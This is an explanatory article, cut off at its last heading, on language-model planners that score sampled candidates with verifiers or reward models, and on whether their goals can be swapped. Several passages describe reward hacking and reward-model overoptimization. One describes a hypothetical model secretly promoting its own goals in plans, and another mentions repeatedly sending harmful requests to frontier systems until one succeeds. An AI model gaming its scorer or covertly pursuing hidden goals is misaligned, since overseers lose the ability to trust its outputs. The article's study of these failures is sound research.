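# Language-model planners whose goal is supplied in text or by a verifier

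## What a language-model planner is and where its goal sits

A language-model planner is a program that uses a large language model to write candidate answers or plans, scores them against a goal, and keeps the ones that score best. Researchers have built such planners to solve maths problems, write code, shop on websites and stack toy blocks in simulation. The goal is usually outside the model, in a few lines of text or a short scoring program, so it can be changed quickly with a text editor. It is harder to tell whether the system then pursues the new goal as well as it pursued the old one. The answer bears on a long-running dispute in AI safety about whether a system's ability to achieve goals is independent of which goals it has.

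### From word probabilities to a planner

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The network takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Exponentiating those scores and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is then a product:

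$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the network gives "eight" a probability of 0.3 after "The party starts at", and then gives "sharp" a probability of 0.1 once "eight" is added. The continuation "eight sharp" then has a probability of 0.03. To write text, a program picks a token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it and runs the network again, so the same prompt can give different answers. A model's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to outputs for a prompt before any search or selection. Changing the prompt changes the prior but not the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training.

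*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys programs that call a model many times. Its opening example is a theorem prover of about a dozen lines. The program samples five proofs with "Prove by contradiction" in front of the theorem and five with "Prove by induction". It then pastes all ten into a new prompt to have the model choose the best, and returns the reply.

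That is already a complete planner. The model acts as the proposer when given the two proving prompts and as the evaluator when given the closing question. A separately trained network or an ordinary program could also be the evaluator. The selection rule is "Draw ten, return the winner".

More elaborate planners score partial solutions and generate further samples from the promising ones. Tree of Thoughts, for example, has a model rate partial solutions to an arithmetic puzzle. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) describes these systems in reinforcement learning terms. A policy picks an action given the current state and the goal, a value function estimates how good a state is, and a transition model predicts the result of an action. One language model can fill all three roles under different prompts, while conventional code runs the search.

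### Where the goal enters

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) uses the everyday example of organizing a Valentine's Day party. Suppose a planner must organize one for twenty guests as cheaply as possible, and it generates fifty plans and returns one. Somebody then decides they want a party that the guests will remember for years, so they change the prompt or the scoring function and keep the model's weights fixed. This change is a goal swap.

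Editing the proposer's prompt changes which plans it suggests. For example, it might suggest hired bands and rented boats instead of pot-luck suppers. If the evaluator's prompt still asks for low cost, the planner returns the cheapest of these extravagant plans, which probably isn't what anyone wanted.

Editing only the evaluator's prompt changes the ranking of the fifty frugal plans in the pool, but not the plans themselves. The planner then returns the most memorable pot-luck supper, which might be very good. It can't return a plan with a boat, because it can only select from the plans the proposer wrote and none of them included one.

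The goal can also sit in an external scoring function, such as a script that adds up the prices in each plan. Changing the goal then means writing new code, and nobody has code for "memorable", so the programmer would have to use a proxy such as hours of live music, or train a reward model, a network that predicts how good people would find a plan. But a script can encode goals that no host would think of, such as a total of exactly £217.43. If it rewards only plans that meet that goal, the fifty frugal plans will almost certainly all fail. Successes should become much more common if the proposer's prompt also includes the figure, since a model can pad a shopping list until the total matches. The two set-ups have the same goal and weights but differ in coverage, the share of the prior that falls on outputs that meet the goal.

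A thorough swap therefore changes the goal for both the proposer and the evaluator. One of the evaluator prompts that Li reproduces states the goal that the orange block should end up on the blue block. The proposed action stacks it on the red one, and the verdict is "bad". Changing the goal line changes the correct verdict. But Li also lists planners with no separate evaluator prompt, which score a step by the probability the model gave it when proposing it, or by how often the same answer recurs across samples. The goal can then be swapped only in the proposer's prompt, and the score measures how typical an answer is for that model rather than whether it serves the goal.

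### Direct and amortized optimization

Why should the pool of candidates resist a new goal at all, if the prompt can simply ask for it? A distinction that the researcher Beren Millidge (2022) drew in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* helps here. Direct optimization means searching for the best action at the moment of decision, as a chess engine does when it unrolls a tree of possible moves. With $R$ for the score and $x$ for the situation, the system computes

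$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} R(a, x)$$

Amortized optimization does its work beforehand. Training takes a dataset $D$ of situations paired with good solutions $y^{*}$, and fits a network $f_\phi$ that maps one straight to the other, with $L$ measuring the error:

$$\phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{*}) \sim D}\left[ L\big(y^{*}, f_{\phi}(x)\big) \right]$$

After training, the amortized network handles each new situation in a single pass, which takes little compute. With unlimited computing power, direct optimization would find the best solution, but the amortized network would still only make the best guess about solutions that its dataset allows.

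A commenter on the essay gave an example from language models. A developer can use the same reward model either to train the language model until single answers score well (amortized), or to filter many answers from an unchanged language model (direct). Replacing the reward model changes the filtering system's next answer, but the trained model behaves as before until somebody retrains it. Millidge makes the general point in a later essay, *Orthogonality is expensive*. When the world model, planner and reward function are separate components, each can be replaced without changing the others, whereas a policy trained on reward A may do very badly on reward B. Developers still train such policies because running them takes far less compute.

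A language model on its own is an amortized system, and a planner wraps direct optimization around it. Millidge expected advanced AI to be a likely hybrid of the two, and mostly amortized, because amortization saves a great deal of computing and humans seem to work that way too, though he called himself highly uncertain. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is also a hybrid, but its core is direct optimization, with a learned policy to suggest moves and a learned value function to shorten the search. The distinction between a language model and a planner is less clear for models that reason in writing before they answer, since Millidge counts such chains of thought as a rudimentary form of direct optimization.

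Some people had hoped to solve the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) by prompting a future model for a textbook from the year 2100 that contains the solution. Millidge argues from the same distinction that this cannot work even in theory. A model such as GPT learns the distribution of its training text, in his example the internet as of 2022, and a real textbook from 2100 has zero probability of appearing in that text. The text can include people in 2022 speculating about what such a book might say, so a better model would imitate that speculation better. Only an error of generalization could produce the real book. He expects such errors to become rarer as models improve, though he allows that an intermediate level of capability might offer the best chance of a useful one.

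This argument is convincing for a single sample from a model of existing text, but less so for a planner. The book's probability is zero in the existing text, but the model computes its own probabilities from exponentials, so they never quite reach zero. A planner can also succeed when the whole book is unlikely, provided each correct step is likely enough to appear in a feasible number of samples and the planner has some way to recognise it. A proof checker can do this for a theorem, but nothing comparable exists for a textbook on alignment, so I don't expect search to produce one.

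Training data can also go beyond human writing. Another commenter pointed out that in reinforcement learning, extra computing power mostly goes into generating new experience, which can include solutions nobody had written down.

### Why the answer matters for AI risk

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Millidge splits it into two questions: whether people could build a capable system for any given goal, and whether one running system could switch between arbitrary goals. Swapping a planner's goal tests the second, though several commenters objected that the thesis was only ever about the first.

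If a planner's goal can be swapped freely, its capability is separate from that goal and will work for whatever goal somebody supplies. Nate Soares gives a worrying version of this view in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects capable systems to converge on the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, because many different training tasks teach them. Those lessons leave open what a system optimizes for, and he sees no comparable pressure towards optimizing for what people want. *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse*, a review of the debate that followed, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities, and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have.

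As in Soares's picture, a planner with an editable goal has an open slot for the goal, but a person fills the slot with readable text. Soares worries about goals that training leaves behind and nobody can readily edit. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are optimistic because of this difference. They recall a robot-learning experiment in which the designers wanted bricks stacked and rewarded the height of the underside of a red Lego brick. The system learned to flip the brick over. A language agent would get the instruction in English and interpret it with a language model's common sense. They start from a published estimate that, given human-level AI, the chance of a catastrophe through loss of control is roughly 10%. For language agents, they calculate 0.05% with large discounts and 1.9% with modest ones. The discounts are assumptions, so these figures are not evidence for the argument and show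 only how much it would lower the risk if it were right.

Making the goal easy to swap also helps people with bad goals. The philosopher Yum argues that aligning AI systems will probably make the world less safe on balance, because an obedient system is a better tool for malicious actors. In a reply, Kirk-Giannini shares many of these concerns and points out that the original claim covered only loss of control.

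If a planner's goals can't be swapped freely, then training has tied its capability to certain goals. This could be reassuring if the model plans badly for harmful ends, or alarming if goals from training persist regardless of the goal in the text file. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* took a middle position, suggesting that language models can pursue any goal that is plausible under their training data, which includes roughly any goal a human might have. Many human goals have been harmful, so that restriction would do little to prevent misuse.

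### Proposal, evaluation and willingness

A route-finding algorithm is the ideal case of a planner whose goal can be swapped freely. *What's General-Purpose Search* calls such a procedure retargetable because it accepts any start and end point on the map, and works as well for Seattle as for Sacramento. A language-model planner can fall short of this ideal in its proposals, in its evaluations, or in what might loosely be called its willingness.

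Proposal fails when the outputs the goal requires are so improbable under the prompt that no practical number of samples includes one. The £217.43 party is a mild case, because adding a line to the prompt fixes it. There may be no such fix for a goal that requires ideas far from anything in the training data.

Evaluation fails when the planner has a good candidate but ranks a worse one above it. This happens partly because scores only approximate what the user wants. Welleck and colleagues distinguish three levels: the user's real standard of acceptability, a reward function that approximates that standard, and the score the program computes, which approximates the reward function. A planner that maximizes hours of live music may book a bad band for nine hours. This is reward hacking, in which a plan scores well on the evaluator but fails the goal the evaluator was meant to measure.

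Learned evaluators also make ordinary estimation errors. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) defines its verifier as an estimate of the probability that a chain of reasoning is correct, calculated by multiplying the estimates for the individual steps. If the estimate for each of ten steps is 0.99 when it should be 0.95, the result for the chain is about 0.90 instead of 0.60. A verifier in the stricter sense is a program or formal checker that tests the candidate without a language model's judgement. It avoids this kind of error but still tests only the conditions its programmer wrote down.

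Willingness fails when the model has the abilities that a goal requires and does not apply them to that goal. The word describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. Refusal is the obvious form, but Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a quieter one. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of abilities} - \text{random score}}$$

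In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using a noisy measuring tool as often as it liked. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers that this accuracy would allow. If random choice gives 15 cm, full use of ability gives 18 cm and the model reaches 17 cm, its goal-directedness is two thirds. Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 got less than the full score on at least one task, often because they took too few measurements, and prompts urging more effort helped only somewhat. The scores are a poor guide to present systems because those models are now old and the study left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. The method remains more useful than the scores because it separates a model's ability from how fully the model uses it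 to pursue a given goal.

A model can also drift from its assigned goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent navigated grid worlds competently but was biased by goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether an advanced model could develop its own goals and write party plans that secretly promote them. They think this unlikely, partly because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent. That premise looks weak, since a model may be able to infer this from its inputs. In the block-stacking tests of Everitt and colleagues, the model received instructions, chose actions and was shown the results, which is fairly strong evidence that its outputs were driving an agent.

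All of these failures look the same from outside because the planner returns a bad answer in each case. Inspecting the pool of candidate plans separates some of them. If the pool contains a good plan that was not selected, the fault is in the evaluator. If it contains no good plan, the model may have been unable to write one, or training may have made it unlikely to write one for that particular goal. Drawing more samples will not distinguish these two explanations. A better check is to give the model a different goal that requires the same skill and see whether it shows that skill.

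## Repeated sampling with an exact verifier

The simplest language-model planner samples $N$ answers to one prompt, checks each with a verifier and returns one that passes. The verifier might be a proof checker or a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the correct output. This section assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Verifier errors therefore can't cause a bad result, and the planner's performance after a goal swap depends only on how often the model writes an answer that meets the new goal.

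### The arithmetic of many attempts

Let $p$ be the probability that a single sample passes. This is the coverage for that prompt. One sample fails with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent samples all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$P(\text{success}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.01$ and 100 samples, the chance that they all fail is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the planner succeeds 63% of the time.

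If someone keeps the prompt but replaces the test with one that a sample passes with probability 0.000001, a run of 100 samples succeeds only about once in 10,000 runs. For a 50% chance of success, the number of samples $N$ must satisfy $(1-p)^N = \tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives $N \approx 0.693/p$ when $p$ is small. The planner can still pursue the new goal, but it needs about 693,000 samples instead of 69, or 10,000 times as many.

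### How far selection moves the planner from the prior

Some evaluators give a graded score instead of a pass or a fail, and best-of-N then returns the highest scorer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out how likely each answer is to come back. Let $F(y)$ be the prior probability that a sample scores no higher than answer $y$, and $F^{-}(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of $N$ samples scores no higher than $y$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $F(y)^N$. Subtracting the chance that all $N$ score strictly lower leaves the chance that the planner returns $y$ itself, provided no two answers tie:

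$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^{-}(y)^N$$

Suppose a model writes a bad answer 50% of the time, a fair one 40% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. If the planner draws two samples and returns the better one, its answer is bad 25% of the time, fair 56% of the time and good 19% of the time.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far this new distribution is from the prior $\pi$. It is the average, over the answers the planner returns, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one:

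$$D(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_N(y) \log \frac{\pi_N(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Natural logarithms give the result in units called nats. There is a short way to calculate it if the model has so many possible answers that each is very improbable. Rank the answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single sample's rank $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of $N$ ranks then has density $N u^{N-1}$, and

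$$D = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which several earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It can be much too high when some answers are common. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, only one of which is desirable. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases.

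The same reasoning caps the divergence at $\log(1/p)$ for any pass-or-fail goal, because further selection has no effect once every returned answer passes. For $p = 0.01$ the cap is 4.6 nats. With 100 samples the bound is 3.6 nats and the true divergence is about 2.3. To meet the one-in-a-million goal reliably, the planner has to move almost 13.8 nats from the prior. Sampling achieves this slowly, since going from 100 samples to a million raises the bound only from 3.6 to 12.8 nats. The formula for $\pi_N$ also implies that no answer can become more than $N$ times as probable as it was in the prior.

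Selection with a pass-or-fail test also leaves the passing answers in their original proportions. In the earlier example, a party plan had to cost exactly £217.43. If nine in ten of the model's plans with that total reach it by adding a vague line for "miscellaneous", and the tenth is properly costed, the planner will return a padded plan nine times in ten when it succeeds, however many samples it draws. So even with a perfect verifier, the model's training determines how the planner meets the goal, unless the test also rules out padding.

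### Putting the goal in the prompt

So far the prompt has stayed the same. But $p$ depends on the prompt $x$ as well as on the test $R$, which gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail:

$$p(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

A goal swap can change $R$, $x$ or both. Suppose the model's party plans have totals spread evenly over 50,000 possible amounts. If the target of £217.43 appears only in the test, the planner would need about 35,000 plans for an even chance of hitting it. If adding the target to the prompt raises $p$ to 0.3, two plans are enough. The test is still useful because 70% of plans would miss the target. Adding the target to the prompt helps only because the model learned in training to use goals stated in prompts, so stating a goal that it cannot interpret would not have this effect.

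If $p$ is exactly zero, $1-(1-p)^N$ is zero for every $N$, so drawing more samples won't help. The model's own probabilities never quite reach zero, though *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many correct answers are too improbable to appear in any realistic number of samples. Exact zeros come from the sampling program's settings. A common setting discards the least likely tokens at each step, so an answer that needs a discarded token can never appear unless someone changes the settings, the prompt or the model.

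Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, call these cases blind spots. They show that as samples increase, the success rate of a planner with a perfect selector approaches the share of problems with $p$ above zero, which may be well under 100%. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, applies the point to agents that improve themselves by testing changes to the prompts and tools around a frozen model. If the model fails systematically rather than occasionally, these agents have no good behaviour to select.

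An experiment can't distinguish a blind spot from a very small $p$. After $N$ failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is about $3/N$, so 10,000 failures are still consistent with a $p$ of 0.0003.

### What happens with thousands of samples

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran this planner on five sets of problems: two of maths word problems, one of theorems for the Lean proof checker, one of programming-contest questions, and SWE-bench Lite, in which a model must fix real faults in open-source software. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem, or 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a long exchange with software tools. Every attempt started from the same prompt and used no information from the others, so the planner learned nothing from failed candidates, unlike the evolutionary systems that come later.

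They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ samples would give a noisy estimate, so they drew a larger number $N$, counted the $C_i$ correct ones for problem $i$, and calculated the chance that a random subset of $k$ includes at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1 - \frac{\binom{N-C_i}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}\right)$$

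Here $M$ is the number of problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open programming model, solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the contest questions with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved more software bugs than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price.

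The most useful result for goal swaps comes from Pythia, a family of eight older models. On the harder set of word problems, the tiny Pythia-160M solved 0.27% with one sample per problem and 57% with 10,000. On the contest questions, none of the eight models solved any, even with 10,000 samples per question. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training included too little code. The comparison is close to a goal swap because the weights and the sampling procedure stayed the same while the task and its test changed.

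The 57% probably includes some lucky guesses, because the check covered only the final answer and 10,000 attempts allow many guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 successful solutions and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, but those solutions came from a much stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and were for the easier word problems. The zero on contest questions is more trustworthy, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

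These models are now old, but the shape of their curves has an explanation that should outlast them. Brown and colleagues found that coverage often followed $\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx a k^b$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data. This is a power law, and improves much more slowly than the formula $1-(1-p)^N$ might suggest. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) resolves the mismatch. On any single problem with success chance $p_i$, the shortfall does shrink exponentially:

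$$-\log(\text{pass}_i\text{@}k) \approx (1-p_i)^k$$

But $p_i$ varies widely between problems, with a long tail of problems where it is tiny. As $k$ grows, the planner soon solves the easy problems and makes slow progress through the tail, and the average follows a power law. The same pattern appeared when the researchers repeatedly sent frontier systems 159 harmful requests and counted how often one succeeded.

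Because the chance $p$ that a single sample succeeds varies between problems, the average success rate is a poor guide to how many problems more samples will solve. If every problem has $p = 0.01$, then 100 samples per problem solve 63% of them. If half have $p = 0.02$ and the other half have $p = 0$, the single-sample score is still 1%, but 100 samples per problem solve only 43%, and no number of samples solves more than 50%.

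Newer models solve far more tasks on the first attempt and can level off after fewer attempts. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 nano on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software faults. The model solved 67.0% of the tasks with one attempt, 79.0% with at least one of eight attempts, and 79.2% with at least one of 16. It may have almost no chance of solving the remaining fifth. Faulty tests could also account for some of these failures, as Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution.

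### Does reinforcement learning narrow the model's reach?

Developers can also use a verifier during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each problem, the verifier checks them, and training makes the passing answers more probable and the failing ones less so. This amortizes the search, as described in the previous section, because the model learns to produce on its first try answers that used to take it many tries.

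Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether such training also lets a model solve problems that it could not have solved before, given enough tries. They compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions that had gone through this training, on maths, code and questions about images. With one sample the trained versions won. With tens or hundreds of samples the original base models caught up and overtook them. In one run, the researchers tracked a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on competition maths problems that it had not seen in training:

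| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can make a model better at one try and worse at 256, as a made-up example with two problems shows. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in one try. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. Training raises the chance on one problem to 90% and cuts the other to 0.01%. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to about 51% because 256 samples now rarely include a solution to the second problem.

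On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its rare successes. On the hardest solvable problems in a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

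Yue and colleagues suggest that the prior both makes the training possible and causes the narrowing. Without a prior, the model would almost never write a sensible proof, so the verifier would have nothing to reward. But the model trains on its own samples, and those that depart far from the prior are usually nonsense and score zero, so training reinforces what was already fairly probable. By contrast, a distilled model, trained on solutions written by a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of samples tested.

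One reply was that the training had been too short and its tasks too familiar. Liu and colleagues (2025) developed ProRL, a longer training programme with measures to keep the model exploring. They argued that reinforcement learning can substantially expand what a model can solve in domains where its earlier training was weak. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, then compared ProRL models with their starting model on individual questions, using up to 16,384 samples for each.

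They found that the ProRL model kept an advantage on one graph-colouring task at every number of samples tested. On another, it answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the ProRL model led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024. Across all the benchmarks, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

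So longer training can let models solve some questions they couldn't solve before, which contradicts the strongest reading of Yue and colleagues, but in these tests they still lost more questions than they gained. The losses were modest, since the ProRL model could still solve about 93% of the questions its starting model could. Some rarely solved questions will have changed category by chance, but chance alone would hardly produce more than three losses for every gain.

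Narrowing does not seem to be an unavoidable result of training. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same maths dataset, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitation of worked solutions. On a set of science and maths questions, the reinforcement-learning model scored 41% with one attempt and the imitation model 36%. With 256 attempts, the imitation model scored 67%, the base model 63% and the reinforcement-learning model 55%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on those, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This supports Yue and colleagues' explanation of the cause, because the new ability came with help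 from outside the model's own samples.

These studies tested trained models on new problems but never changed the goal, which was always a correct answer. Still, the results suggest why changing the goal after training could be difficult. Wu and colleagues drew 32 answers per question and measured how varied the final answers were, using entropy, which is zero if all 32 agree. ProRL training raised accuracy from 54.5% to 65.4% and cut the entropy from 1.30 to 0.66. That is an improvement if the goal is a correct answer. But suppose a teacher wants plausible wrong answers for a multiple-choice exam and changes the verifier to accept them, leaving the prompt as it was. The base model's varied mistakes would include many such answers, and the trained model would produce fewer. If training had cut the chance that a sample is useful from 0.01 to 0.0001, a 50% chance of getting at least one useful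 answer would take about 6,900 samples instead of 69.

A prompt that asks for wrong answers would probably restore much of the variety. Narrowing should therefore matter most when someone changes the verifier but not the prompt, or when the new goal needs an approach that training has made rare under any prompt. It matters only to a planner that draws many samples. A planner that draws four or eight samples will usually do better with the trained model, if the goal is close to the one used in training.

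### Producing an answer and recognising it

A planner can achieve these pass@k figures only if something recognises the correct answer when it appears, and for many goals no program can do this. Brown and colleagues measured the difference this makes on maths word problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As the number of samples increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When the planner had to choose an answer by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. A majority vote can't find a rare correct answer, and the errors of reward models need a separate section.

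Sunkaraneni and colleagues distinguish coverage from identifiability, which is whether the available evidence distinguishes a good candidate from a bad one. They prove with a simple construction that coverage does not guarantee identifiability. If one of 100 options is secretly bad and a model proposes each equally often, 99% of its proposals are good, but nothing in the pool indicates which option is bad, and more samples add no information about it. The selector needs other evidence, such as the result of running the code.

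Majority voting can make a weak judge reliable. Suppose a judge that compares a good candidate with a bad one picks the good one with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+\sigma$. The majority of $r$ independent votes is then wrong with probability at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$. For a judge that is right 60% of the time, this bound falls below 1% at 231 votes. The bound assumes that the votes are independent, but a model that misreads a piece of code may misread it the same way every time.

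In a test on SWE-bench Verified, language models judged eight attempts by GPT-5.4 nano at each task without seeing the hidden tests that decided the score. With their choices, the planner solved 76.4% of tasks, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt and 79.0% for a selector that always picked a correct attempt when there was one. The judges therefore recovered 78% of the possible gain. In 89% of the tasks the planner still failed, none of the eight attempts was correct. The judges did much worse on candidates from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, recovering only 24% of the possible gain. Letting them read the surrounding code raised this to 40% with the same candidates.

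For a goal swap, then, recognition carries over completely if somebody can write an exact test for the new goal. Real tests are often less than exact. Brown and colleagues ran the contest questions' own reference solutions through their tests, and for 35 of 122 problems the tests rejected at least one solution listed as correct. A false rejection like this costs extra samples. A false acceptance is worse, and becomes more damaging as the goal gets harder. If a test wrongly accepts a bad answer with probability $f$, the share of accepted answers that are really correct is

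$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

If a test wrongly passes one bad answer in a thousand and $p = 0.01$, about 91% of the answers it accepts are correct. For the one-in-a-million goal, with an equally reliable test, the share drops to 0.1%. Drawing more samples makes the planner more likely to return an answer, but that answer will still be wrong 999 times in 1,000.

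## Best-of-N sampling with a learned reward model

A best-of-N planner can pursue goals that no program can test, such as a memorable party or a helpful answer, if a reward model scores its candidates. Drawing more samples makes the pool more likely to contain a good candidate, but because the scores are only estimates, it also makes the pool more likely to contain a bad candidate with a mistakenly high score.

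### Training a goal from comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. It learns from comparisons. To train one for memorable parties, a developer might show people pairs of party plans and record which plan in each pair they expect to remember longer. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of preferring plan $a$ to plan $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

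$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

A plan with a one-point lead has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one with a three-point lead has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average of $-\log P$ over the choices people made.

The reward model and the proposer are separate files. The developer can change the goal without changing the proposer by loading a reward model trained on other comparisons, for example about which party would be most relaxing.

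Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) show in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* how much accuracy depends on the reward model. They stored 512 answers to each of 1,319 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and scored the same answers with two reward models of similar size, OASST and Skywork. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from taking the best of 256 answers instead of a single one.

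| Proposer | Scored by OASST | Scored by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With OASST, two of the three planners did worse than if they had returned their first answer. The goal in both columns was a correct answer, so this swap changed how well the evaluator measured the goal. The pools contained the same answers, so the whole difference came from selection.

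A new reward model can be loaded in seconds, but training one requires data, which usually come from some model's outputs. If people compared only plans for pot-luck suppers, the reward model has learned nothing directly about parties on boats. If a developer then edits the proposer's prompt to ask for extravagant parties, the candidates will include boat parties, and their scores will be unreliable. A thorough goal swap changes both the prompt and the reward model, and these changes can interfere with each other because the new prompt can produce candidates unlike those the reward model scored accurately.

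### When more selection makes answers worse

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large model. They then ran best-of-N with the small models and used the large one to score the samples the small models ranked highest.

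As $N$ increased, the small model's score for the winner kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the planner's answers and the prior. The true reward followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the true reward peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples and is down to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$ and then tested it at up to 60,000 samples, where it still fitted.

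Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true reward to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then selecting for a higher score still raises the true reward, but only by half as much as the score.

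Their larger proposer was no more prone to this than the smaller one. Both peaked at almost the same divergence, although the larger one gained less from selection because it started from better answers. The researchers tried only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about how today's much larger models behave.

Better reward models move the peak, but more data help slowly. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data they found the value of $N$ that gave the highest true reward. That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons $M$. Their theory gives the achievable gain, with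 $K$ for the divergence from the prior, as proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Either comparisons or selection sets the limit, whichever is scarcer. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, by only 1.4. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. When the goal changes, a few thousand comparisons can therefore give a usable evaluator, but a planner that relies on it should select less aggressively than one whose reward model was trained on far more data.

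### Why rare goals are harder to score

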